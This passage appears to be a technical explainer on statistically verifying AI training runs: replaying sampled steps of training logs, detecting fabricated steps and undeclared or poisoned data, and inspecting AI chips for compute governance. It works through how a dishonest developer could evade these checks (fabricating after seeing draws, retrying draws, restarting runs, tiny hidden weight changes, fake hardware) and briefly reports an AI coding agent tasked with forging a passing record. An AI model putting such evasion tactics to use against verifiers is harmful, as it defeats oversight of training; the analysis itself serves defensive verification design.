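| 5 | 10,000 | 100 | 1,470 | 47,500 |

The verifier catches the fabricated stretch if just one replay lands inside its 500 steps, and replaying five steps there exposes the fabrication as well as replaying all 500 would. The probability of catching the single altered step equals the share of steps the verifier replays, whatever the segment length.

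Short segments can still make one altered step easier to detect when the verifier replays the segment containing it. Under the earlier rough model for partly computed segments, skipping one step out of 50 gives an error of about √(1/50), or 0.14, while skipping one out of five gives about √(1/5), or 0.45. With a tolerance of 0.3, the verifier would miss the first and catch the second. Shorter segments can therefore make each replay more reliable, but they can't raise detection above the share of segments replayed.

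AFTune's measurements show that smaller blocks are faster to replay but slow training more and need more storage. For Llama-3.1-8B, reducing a block from four layers and eight steps to two layers and four steps cuts its computation to a quarter, but its replay time falls only from 48.2 to 21.0 seconds. The grid grows from 128 blocks to 512. Recording them slows training by 36% instead of 21%, and storage rises from 146 to 201 gigabytes.

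Whether the smaller blocks are worth using depends on what the provider might do. If it skips eight neighbouring steps, the larger blocks give K = 8 and the smaller ones give K = 32. For 95% detection, the client replays 39 of the larger blocks, which takes 31 minutes one after another, or 45 of the smaller ones, which takes 16 minutes. If the provider alters a single block, the client must replay 122 of the larger blocks, which takes 98 minutes, or 487 of the smaller ones, which takes 170 minutes. Using smaller blocks therefore halves the time needed to catch the skipped steps but adds almost three quarters to the time for the single alteration.

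Preparing a block for replay can also take extra computation. To save storage, AFTune by default keeps the weights only at every eighth boundary between groups of steps. If the client draws a block that starts between two saved points, the provider must first recompute the weights from the last saved one. With larger blocks, this takes up to 15.1 seconds per drawn block. A verifier that shortens the segments but keeps the same distance between saved checkpoints will therefore save less work than the number of replayed steps suggests. The recomputed weights must also match the committed hash exactly, so recomputing them requires deterministic training, even though the replay itself allows a tolerance.

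## Checking each training step with a fixed small probability

An AFTune client draws its sample after training has finished, so until then the provider must store enough data to reproduce any block. In Training Witnesses, Liu and Sharma reduce this storage by deciding right after each training step whether to replay it. In their experiments, on models of up to 2 billion parameters, each step has a 1% chance of being replayed.

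A recording program runs on the developer's own machine. At each step, it records fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer's state and the batch, and then of the weights and state that the developer's computation produced. After recording all of these, it turns a hash of the records and a secret key into a random-looking number between 0 and 1. If the number is 0.01 or less, the program repeats the step and compares the results. Otherwise it frees the memory and moves on. The verifier later checks the finished record without repeating any training.

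Each segment in this log is a single step, so N is the number of steps in the run and K is the number of fabricated steps.

### The miss probability

Let p be the probability that the program replays a step. A fabricated step escapes with probability 1 − p. The program decides separately for every step, so the chance that all K fabricated steps escape is

$$P_{\text{miss}}=(1-p)^K$$

Genuine steps don't affect the result, because they pass whether or not the program replays them. The length of the run therefore drops out.

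This is the binomial formula from the storage audit, with the number of fabricated steps K in place of the number of draws n. Each fabricated step has a 1% chance of being replayed, just as each draw had a 1% chance of hitting a damaged block. The numbers are therefore the same as before. At p = 1%, the detection probability reaches 95% when a developer fabricates 299 steps, and 99% at 459 steps.

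| Fabricated steps (K) | Detection at p = 0.1% | Detection at p = 1% | Detection at p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 40% |
| 69 | 6.7% | 50% | 97% |
| 299 | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 459 | 37% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The threshold of 299 steps is 3% of a 10,000-step run but only 0.03% of a million-step run. Detecting this smaller fraction takes more work, since the program replays about 10,000 steps in the longer run, compared with about 100 in the shorter one.

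To choose p, the verifier decides on the smallest K worth catching and the largest acceptable miss probability, m, and solves for p:

$$p=1-m^{1/K}$$

To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of K fabricated steps, a verifier must check each step with a probability p of roughly 3/K. If 1,000 steps in a run of 100,000 are fabricated, p is about 0.3%, which means 299 replays on average.

More replays also raise the chance of a false alarm. If an honest step fails its replay with probability a, an honest run fails with probability 1 − (1 − pa)^N. To keep this below 5% for a million-step run at p = 1%, a must be below about one in 195,000. Liu and Sharma's program replays each step on the same chips, right after the original, which avoids the rounding differences between machines.

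### What the soundness theorem adds

The formula assumes that a fabricated step always fails its replay. Liu and Sharma's soundness theorem (E.12) allows for fabrications that might pass. In the letters used here, the bound is

$$P_{\text{miss}}\le\left(1-p\,\frac{g}{W}+\varepsilon\right)^{K}$$

where W is the number of weights in the model, g is the smallest number of weights that a hidden change must alter, and ε is the negligible chance of breaking the cryptography. Their full expression also has a term for false optimizer states, which always fail a replay, but that term never makes the bound larger.

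The fraction g/W comes from the way the program compares weights. It multiplies each row of a weight matrix by a random matrix with fewer columns, which shortens the row to a few weighted sums, and compares those sums. If a row of 2,000 weights shrinks to 20 sums, a developer who changes the row must alter at least 21 weights to keep all 20 sums the same. During a replay, the program also picks one weight in the whole model at random and compares it exactly. If the sums miss a change, this check catches it with a probability equal to the share of weights altered.

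The fraction g/W therefore corresponds to b, the earlier probability that a fabricated segment fails its replay. In the worst case it is tiny. With 21 altered weights in a billion-weight model, g/W is 0.000000021, and at p = 1% the bound would guarantee 95% detection only after about 14 billion fabricated steps. The theorem by itself gives a verifier almost no protection against a developer who can make such small hidden changes.

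Most cheating would be much easier to catch. Training on undeclared data normally changes a large share of the weights and the sums, so b is close to 1 and the bound is close to (1 − p)^K.

Liu and Sharma also tried to defeat the comparison by altering a model of 100 million parameters so that its output on chosen text changed but the sums stayed the same. The sums still differed by more than the tolerance for every altered model they report. In some tests, they restricted the changes to directions that would leave the sums untouched in exact arithmetic. The differences in those tests probably came from rounding, which gives weaker protection than a proof would.

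### Detection of altered training data

In another experiment, Liu and Sharma swapped, added or removed training sequences without declaring it, then replayed 1% of the steps. They report that this almost always detected the changes when the amount of altered data was large enough to poison a model, according to earlier research. The measured detection rates matched their theoretical prediction almost exactly.

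Replay caught both added and missing sequences, because either change affects the result of a training step. Choi and colleagues' statistical test, which looks for signs that a model has memorized its declared data, could not reliably detect additions.

The experiment spread the altered sequences evenly over the run, which favours the verifier. It measured the amount of cheating in tokens, but the detection probability depends on how many steps those tokens reach. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments contain about 420,000 tokens, or about 410 sequences of 1,024 tokens. If each sequence goes into a different step, a 1% replay rate catches the developer 98% of the time. With four sequences per step, the detection probability falls to 64%. If all the sequences go into one step, which is possible with a batch of half a million tokens, it is 1%.

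### The cost of being ready to replay

Replaying 1% of the steps should add about 1% to the computation. In Liu and Sharma's tests on two chips that shared the work of training, the whole system made training take up to 19% longer. In their breakdown of a single step, most of the extra time went into copying the optimizer's state and writing the record. The program has to do both at every step because the steps to replay are chosen only after they are over.

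They compare their system with an audit by Madrigal-Cianci and Chordia (2026), which also replays a random sample, and find that theirs is much faster. They attribute this to the short sums, which take far less time to handle than full copies of the training state.

The program could also save the state less often. If it draws a step that starts between two saved states, it repeats the training from the last saved state to reach that step. Let c be the time it takes to save a state, as a share of the time for one training step, and let d be the number of steps from one save to the next. A drawn step is on average (d − 1)/2 steps past the last save, so the extra time per training step is

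$$\frac{c}{d}+p\,\frac{d-1}{2}$$

This is lowest at d = √(2c/p). If saving takes a tenth of a step's time and p is 1%, the best distance is about 4.5 steps. Liu and Sharma's printed solution adds 1 under the root, which gives 4.6. Saving every fourth or fifth step adds 4% to the training time, compared with 10% for saving at every step. When p is higher, it is worth saving more often because the program has to repeat the steps between saves more frequently.

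### Compared with a fixed sample

With independent checks, the number of replays varies from run to run. Its average is pN and its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{Np(1-p)}$$

For 100,000 steps at p = 1%, the number of replays averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 31, so about 95% of runs have between 938 and 1,062 replays. A verifier that sets aside enough compute for 1,100 replays will run out in about one run in a thousand.

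In short logs, the number of replays varies more relative to its average. The verifier replayed ten of the 83 segments in SciCheck's image-classifier log. If it had instead replayed each segment with probability 10/83, it would still have averaged ten replays, but would have made five or fewer about 6% of the time and 15 or more about 7% of the time.

This variation slightly lowers the chance of detection. With nine of the 83 segments fabricated, five replays miss all of them 55% of the time, ten miss them 30% of the time and 15 miss them 15% of the time. Making five fewer replays than ten raises the miss probability by 26 percentage points, more than the 15 points by which five extra replays lower it. A verifier that made five replays in half of its audits and 15 in the other half would average ten replays but miss 35% of the time.

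The formula from the log of 2,500 segments, (1 − n/N)^K, allows an exact comparison. It is an upper bound on the miss probability for a fixed sample of n segments, and the exact miss probability for independent checks with p = n/N. A fixed sample of n segments therefore always does at least as well as independent checks that average n segments.

| Fabricated segments out of 83 | Miss probability, ten fixed replays | Miss probability, ten replays on average |
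|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| 4 | 59.2% | 59.8% |
| 9 | 29.5% | 31.5% |
| 25 | 2.1% | 4.0% |

Catching at least one of nine fabricated segments 95% of the time takes 23 replays with a fixed sample and an average of 23.5 with independent checks. In a long training run, the difference almost disappears. If 299 of 100,000 steps are fabricated, a fixed sample of 1,000 catches at least one 95.07% of the time, and checking each step independently with a 1% probability does so 95.05% of the time.

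### When the developer sees the draws

Independent checks make up for this small loss if the developer learns the draws during training. In SciCheck, the verifier reveals a fixed number of draws epoch by epoch, so once the developer has seen them all, it can safely fabricate the rest of the training.

In the example of ten draws from a log of 83 segments, assume for simplicity that the verifier announces after each segment whether it was drawn. If a developer skips the last nine segments without regard to these announcements, the verifier catches it 70.5% of the time.

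A more careful developer trains honestly for 74 segments and counts the draws. In 29.5% of runs, all ten draws have already appeared, and it can fabricate the last nine segments without risk. In the other runs, it finishes the training honestly. It gets away with fabrication as often as the first developer but is never caught.

On average, the tenth draw falls around segment 76, which leaves six or seven segments that the developer can fabricate without being caught. Before the tenth draw, the developer can also use the number of draws so far to estimate the risk of detection. Suppose 60 segments are done and the developer considers fabricating nine of the remaining 23. The risk is 39% if nine draws have appeared and one is left, but 94% if only five have appeared and five are left.

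With independent checks, counting the replays so far doesn't help the developer predict later ones. Every remaining segment still has a 12% chance of being replayed, so fabricating nine always carries a 68.5% risk of detection. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this rule as a remedy but have not tested it. For this log, protecting against a developer who watches the draws lowers the detection probability by only two percentage points.

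The verifier must not cap the number of replays. If it stopped after the tenth, a developer who had counted ten would again know that the rest of the run would not be checked. A verifier with limited compute should instead choose a smaller p and reserve some compute for runs that need more replays than average.

### A fixed number of draws in each epoch

A verifier can also draw the same number of segments from every epoch, which fixes the number of replays without revealing later draws. The developer commits each whole epoch before learning which segments the verifier drew from it, and those draws don't help the developer predict the next epoch's draws.

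Suppose a log has 100 epochs of 100 segments each, and the verifier replays one random segment from every epoch. This takes exactly 100 replays, the same as the average when each segment is checked independently with probability 1%. If the developer fabricates 50 segments in a single epoch, the verifier has a 50% chance of catching the fabrication, compared with 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%, under independent checks. If the developer instead fabricates one segment in each of 50 epochs, both methods have a 39.5% chance of catching it.

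Drawing a fixed number per epoch is therefore never worse than independent checks at the same rate, and it makes the workload predictable. But the developer must keep an epoch's checkpoints until the verifier announces the draws. For the small networks in SciCheck, this took at most 140 megabytes at the middle model size. Liu and Sharma's program decides after every step, so it stores very little, but it can't fix the number of replays in advance without making later draws predictable.

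### Trying again after an unlucky draw

Independent draws don't help if the developer can repeat them until it gets the result it wants. Suppose it could calculate the random number for a false step before recording the step. About one time in 100, the step would be selected for replay, and the developer could alter the false weights slightly and recalculate until it wasn't, which would reduce the detection probability to zero.

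Liu and Sharma's program prevents this by keeping its key secret and changing it after each use. But the key is on the developer's machine, hidden only by software. Liu and Sharma did not commission a professional security audit and don't claim the protection is complete. As a limited test, they gave the compiled program to Kimi K3, an AI model set up as a coding agent, and asked it to produce a false record that would pass. It had not succeeded after eight hours.

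A developer could also abandon a run when the program draws a false step, then start again from the beginning. Liu and Sharma argue that at p = 1% it would take an average of 100 complete training runs to get one through. That is true only for a developer who fabricates about 459 steps. The average number of attempts is

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)^K}$$

The expected number of attempts needed to avoid detection is about 20 for 299 fabricated steps and 1.01 for a single fabricated step. A developer should therefore expect to restart many times only if they need to fabricate many steps.

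A separate rule in their protocol protects against restarts. The verifier registers each run under a unique number and counts an abandoned run as a rejection, so the developer has only one attempt. Honest runs can also stop early, for example when a chip fails. A verifier that enforces this rule must therefore let an interrupted run continue from its last recorded step, without giving the developer a second draw for any step already recorded.

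## Inspecting AI chips through the year: several independent inspections

A developer who wants to hide an entire training run won't hand over a log of it, so Shavit's 2023 proposal starts with inspecting the chips. Each AI chip would save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory at random moments. Inspectors would regularly draw chips at random from a register of chips and their owners. For each chip drawn, they would check the serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes of the snapshots. The developer would have to supply a training log that accounts for every snapshot, and the verifier would replay segments of that log.

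Inspectors return throughout the year, so a developer has to escape detection in every round to keep a long run hidden. Similarly, a developer who fabricates part of a training log has to escape detection by every inspector who checks it.

### The sampling equation

Shavit's Equation 1 gives the number of chips that inspectors must draw in each round. In the letters used here, it is

$$n\ge\frac{\ln m}{\ln\left(1-\frac{H}{vTN}\left(1-e^{-rt}\right)\right)}\cdot\frac{t}{T}$$

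| Letter | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| N | Chips the developer owns | 100,000 |
| H | Arithmetic operations in the run | 9.9 × 10^24 |
| v | Operations one chip can do in a day | 8.64 × 10^19 |
| T | Length of the run | 365 days |
| t | Time between inspection rounds | 30 days |
| r | Average snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| m | Largest acceptable miss probability | 10% |
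| n | Chips inspected in each round | 64 |

The derivation in Shavit's appendix starts with the smallest number of chips that can finish the run in T days. One chip does vT operations in that time, so a run of H operations needs K = H/(vT) chips. A chip drawn at random from all N chips is one of these with probability K/N.

A chip used in the run can expose it only if the chip has saved a snapshot. Each chip saves snapshots at random moments, averaging r per day, so the number saved in t days follows a Poisson distribution and the chance of none is e^(−rt). With one snapshot every ten days on average, about 5% of the run's chips still have none after 30 days, and the other 95% can expose the run. This share, 1 − e^(−rt), plays the same role as b, the probability introduced earlier that a fabricated segment fails its replay.

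One drawn chip therefore exposes the run with probability bK/N, and a round of n chips misses it with probability (1 − bK/N)^n. The run lasts for T/t rounds. Each round is a fresh draw, so the miss probabilities multiply:

$$P_{\text{miss}}=\left(1-\frac{bK}{N}\right)^{nT/t}$$

Setting this equal to m and solving for n gives Equation 1. (One line of the printed derivation multiplies the detection probabilities instead, which would give the chance that every single round catches the run. The next line is correct.)

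### 771 inspections a year

One entry in Shavit's table is for a run of 9.9 × 10^24 operations, the projected size for a language model with 280 billion parameters. The chip is Nvidia's H100, which does about 10^15 operations per second. The run would take one H100 about 114,600 days, or 314 H100s about one year.

If the developer owns 100,000 chips, K/N is 0.314%. Multiplying by the 95% that hold a snapshot gives 0.298%. For a 90% chance of detection, the inspectors need ln 0.1/ln(1 − 0.00298) = 770.8 draws over the year. That rounds up to the 771 in the table, or 64 chips every 30 days.

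The "T=30 days" in the table's caption must be the time between inspections, not the length of the run. A 30-day run would need 3,819 chips instead of the 314 in the table, and the equation would give 758 inspections a year. The equation gives 771 only for a year-long run with an inspection every 30 days.

The calculation slightly overestimates the number of inspections needed because it assumes in every round that only 95% of the chips in the run hold a snapshot. Snapshots stay on the chip, so by the second round 99.8% of those chips hold at least one. Accounting for this would reduce the 771 inspections by about 35.

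Other rows of the table show how the workload depends on the size of the run. The first two describe language models that OpenAI and Google had already trained, and the others are projections.

| Training run | H100s needed for a year | Inspections a year among 100,000 chips | Inspections a year among 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 10 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| PaLM | 82 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
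| 280 billion parameters | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1 trillion parameters | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

Finding the same run among 100 times as many chips takes 100 times as many inspections, just as finding a fixed number of fabricated segments takes more replays when the log is longer.

The hardware figures date from 2023. Shavit also estimated that finding the 280-billion-parameter run anywhere in the world would take about 232,000 inspections a year, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a more recent count, by the research group Epoch AI, of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If they all ran at Shavit's assumed speed, finding the same run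 would take about 468,000 inspections a year.

Inspectors also can't select a chip that isn't on the register. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. A developer with 314 unregistered chips could complete the example run with no risk of being caught by these inspections.

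*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates on-site inspections as possible today but labour-intensive. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) suggest instead asking owners to send in randomly chosen chips, for example to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. They expect this to add little work for data centres, which already replace failed chips (about 0.45% of chips a year in the fleet they cite). At Shavit's rate of 771 in 100,000, or 0.77%, the requests would outnumber those replacements.

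### Changing the length of the run

A snapshot from early in a run does not prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped before the run exceeded the permitted size. So H counts only the operations after the run passes that size. If the permitted size is also 9.9 × 10^24 operations, the 771 inspections give a 90% chance of catching a run of twice that size. Shavit notes that the verifier can make up for the uncounted early operations by halving H, which raises the number of inspections to about 1,540.

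The equation also assumes that every chip works at full speed. If the chips reached only half their top speed, the run would need 628 of them and 385 inspections would be enough.

The developer might try to avoid detection by using 31 chips for ten years instead of 314 for one. Each round of inspections is then about a tenth as likely to detect the run, but there are ten times as many rounds. Shavit shows that these effects nearly cancel out. In this example, the detection probability falls only from 90% to 89.97%.

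Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection easier. A 12-day run needs about 9,500 chips. Only 70% of them save a snapshot, but that leaves about 6,700 chips with evidence. The next round of 64 inspections catches the run 99% of the time.

This works only if the snapshots still exist when the inspectors arrive. Inspectors who make random visits to nuclear facilities face a similar problem. In *Random Inspection Planning For Misuse Detection In Safeguards*, Krieger, Bevill and colleagues (2021) calculate the chance that inspectors detect misuse before its traces disappear.

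Equation 1 assumes that a single snapshot is enough to prove a violation. But the developer can try to explain the snapshot with a fabricated log, which the verifier must then expose by replay. If the chip inspections find the run 90% of the time and replay exposes the false log 95% of the time, the overall detection probability is 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%. The detection probabilities multiply because both checks must succeed; if one success were enough, the miss probabilities would multiply instead.

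### Five inspections of one log

Suppose a committed log has 1,000 segments, ten of them fabricated. An inspector who replays 50 different segments misses all ten with probability 59.7%, so the detection probability is 40%. If five inspectors each draw 50 segments independently, the chance that they all miss is

$$P_{\text{miss}}=0.597^5\approx 0.076$$

Together, the independent inspectors detect the fabrication 92% of the time. One inspector who replays 250 different segments does the same amount of work but detects it 94% of the time.

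The difference comes from overlap between the draws. All five draws miss a given segment with probability 0.95^5, or 77.4%, so the inspectors replay only about 226 different segments on average, and the other 24 replays are repeats. A single draw of 226 different segments also gives a detection probability of 92%.

The inspectors can avoid this by sharing a list of the segments they have checked. The second inspector then draws from the remaining 950, the third from 900, and so on. If the earlier inspectors found nothing, all ten fabricated segments are still in the pool, so each new inspection is more likely to find one than the inspection before it. The fifth has a 48% chance, compared with 40% for the first.

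| Inspections completed | Different segments, separate draws | Detection, separate draws | Different segments, shared list | Detection, shared list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40.3% | 50 | 40.3% |
| 2 | 98 | 64.3% | 100 | 65.3% |
| 3 | 143 | 78.7% | 150 | 80.5% |
| 4 | 185 | 87.3% | 200 | 89.4% |
| 5 | 226 | 92.4% | 250 | 94.5% |

With a shared list, five inspections are equivalent to one large draw without replacement. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (Huber, 2026) makes the same point about a search for nuclear weapons hidden among 7,852 Starlink satellites. In one plan, inspectors visit a random tenth of the satellites over five years, never the same one twice, and have a 90% chance of recognizing a warhead when they visit a satellite carrying one. If five satellites carry warheads, the inspectors have a 37% chance of finding at least one, which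 Huber thinks may be enough to deter a violator.

At the other extreme, if all five inspectors used the same random seed, they would draw the same 50 segments, and the detection probability would stay at 40%.

A shared list is safe for a committed log because the developer can't change a segment after an inspector has checked it. But a chip that was idle in March can join a forbidden run in April. If inspectors permanently crossed off the chips they checked, five rounds of 64 would leave the developer with 320 chips that no inspector would visit again, enough for the entire 314-chip run. Chip inspectors should therefore draw from the full register every time. They lose little, because 771 draws from 100,000 chips include only about three repeats.

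### One cheat in many logs

*A Scheme for Randomized Inspections*, written for nuclear safeguards, uses the same mathematics for repeated inspections of one plant and for inspections of many facilities. A verifier with many training logs can also use this mathematics, but must first decide whether it expects fabrications in all of the logs or in just one.

Suppose a developer fabricates 1% of the segments in each of its 20 logs, and the verifier replays ten random segments per log. If the logs are long, the verifier has a 90.4% chance of missing the fabrication in any given log. The chance of missing it in all 20 is 0.904^20, or 13%, so the verifier has an 87% chance of catching the developer. Replaying 200 random segments from one long log that is 1% fabricated gives the same chance.

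But the verifier catches only about two of the 20 fabricated logs on average. If the other 18 matter, for instance because other customers rely on those models, the verifier has to respond to the first failure by checking the developer's remaining logs more thoroughly.

The developer can also choose which logs to fabricate. Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, study a similar choice, in which a thief decides how much nuclear material to take from each of several groups of containers. They multiply the probabilities of missing the theft in each group, then search for the split that gives the lowest chance of detection. In their example of a uranium enrichment plant, the thief does best by taking about a fifth of the required amount from the depleted uranium and the rest from the enriched uranium, which inspectors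 would detect 11.2% of the time.

The same thing can happen with two logs of different lengths. Suppose one has 1,000 segments and the other 100, and the developer needs to fabricate ten segments in total. If the verifier replays 50 from each log, the developer will put all ten in the longer one, where the chance of detection is 40%. If the verifier instead divides the 100 replays in proportion to length, with 91 from the longer log and 9 from the shorter, the chance of detection is about 62% wherever the developer puts the ten segments.

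### One bad log among many

Suppose only one of 20 logs contains fabrications, which make up 10% of its segments, and the verifier doesn't know which log it is. All the logs are long and have the same number of segments. By the binomial formula, 29 draws from the bad log give a 95% chance of detection. To be sure of making 29 draws from that log, the verifier has to make 29 from every log, or 580 in total.

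The 19 honest logs don't improve the chance of detection. A verifier will miss nothing in them because there is nothing to find, so each contributes a factor of 1 to the product:

$$P_{\text{miss}}=0.9^{29}\times 1^{19}\approx 0.047$$

Alternatively, the verifier could pool the segments of all 20 logs and draw from them at random. Only 0.5% of the pooled segments are fabricated, so the verifier needs ln 0.05/ln 0.995 = 597.6, or 598 draws. This is slightly more than the other plan requires, because the number of draws from the bad log varies, while the other plan guarantees 29.

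Making only 29 draws from the pool would catch the bad log just 14% of the time. Concentrating the draws on a few logs doesn't help either. If the verifier chose ten logs at random and replayed 58 segments from each, it would again make 580 draws, but half the time the bad log would not be among the ten.

The two plans give different results when the logs vary in length. If the bad log contains only 1% of all the segments instead of 5%, the 598 pooled draws catch it 45% of the time. Drawing 29 segments from every log still catches it 95% of the time. A verifier that wants to vouch for each model should therefore sample every log separately.

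Shavit recommends pooling companies' chips for inspection when a single training run is spread over several companies. Suppose ten companies own 100,000 chips each and secretly contribute about 31 chips each to the 314-chip run. Inspectors who make 771 inspections a year at just one company catch the run only about 20% of the time. To reach 90%, they have to treat all one million chips as a single stock and make about 7,700 inspections.

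### Inspectors who fail together

Multiplying the inspectors' miss probabilities is valid only if both their random draws and their detection failures are independent. If they share software or a loose tolerance, adding inspectors may help as little as adding replays did in the earlier example.

Suppose one in ten fabricated logs contains a kind of fake that always passes the inspectors' replay software, while replaying a segment with any other kind of fake always exposes it. Every fabricated log again has ten fabricated segments out of 1,000, and each inspector independently draws 50 to replay. One inspection then catches 36% of fabricated logs on average, because it catches 40% of the nine in ten that are detectable.

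An inspector who knows only this average might multiply the 64% miss probability by itself for each additional inspection. But every inspection misses the same one in ten logs, so the true miss probability after j inspections is

$$0.1+0.9\times 0.597^{\,j}$$

| Inspections | Detection by multiplying the averages | True detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 59% | 58% |
| 5 | 89% | 83% |
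| 10 | 99% | 89% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 90% |

The error is small for two inspections but grows as the verifier adds more. After five clean inspections, 59% of the fabricated logs that remain undetected contain the fake that always passes. A sixth inspection with the same software would catch 16% of the remaining logs, less than half the share that the first inspection caught.

*Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same effect in medicine. If two tests tend to make the same mistakes, the second is less likely to detect the disease in patients whom the first has missed. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease in sheep, corrects for this by adding a covariance term:

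$$P_{\text{both miss}}=P_1P_2+\text{covariance}$$

The covariance is zero if the tests are independent and positive if they tend to miss the same cases. In the example, multiplying the miss probabilities of two inspections gives 40.7%, but the true chance that both miss is 42.1%. The covariance is the difference, which is 1.5 percentage points when calculated from the unrounded figures.

Chip inspections have allegedly had a blind spot of this kind. A 2026 US indictment, described by Avellar and Grunewald, accuses three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. The scheme allegedly used non-working copies of the missing servers, with serial-number stickers, to deceive inspectors. If the inspectors had only read the stickers, checking more randomly chosen serial numbers wouldn't have exposed the copies. A video tour would have had the same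 weakness.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether the equipment works. They also suggest using serial numbers only as a first check, then verifying a powered-on chip's identity with a cryptographic key, a test that a copied sticker can't pass.

Shavit's equation holds only if every chip saves its snapshots correctly. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the developer has found a way to disable the snapshots without leaving visible damage. The planned detection probability of 90% then falls to 81%, and further inspections cannot raise it above 90%.

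A verifier is more likely to catch a fake with the same number of replays if its inspectors use different methods. If two of the five inspectors in the log example switch to a method that catches every kind of fake, such as an exact match on the original type of chip, the detection probability rises from 83% to 90%. Shavit adds that verifiers could keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does. The developer has to commit to its log before it knows which tests the verifier will run, so it can't design a fake to pass them all.

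Before multiplying inspectors' miss rates together, a verifier should measure how often the inspectors fail together. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* explains how to do this for medical tests, by comparing the results of repeated tests with those expected if the tests were independent. A verifier could have two inspectors replay the same 100 segments, all fabricated for the test. If each misses ten and their errors are independent, they should have only about one missed segment in common. If they have eight in common, the second inspector catches only two of the ten fakes the first missed, instead of the expected nine.
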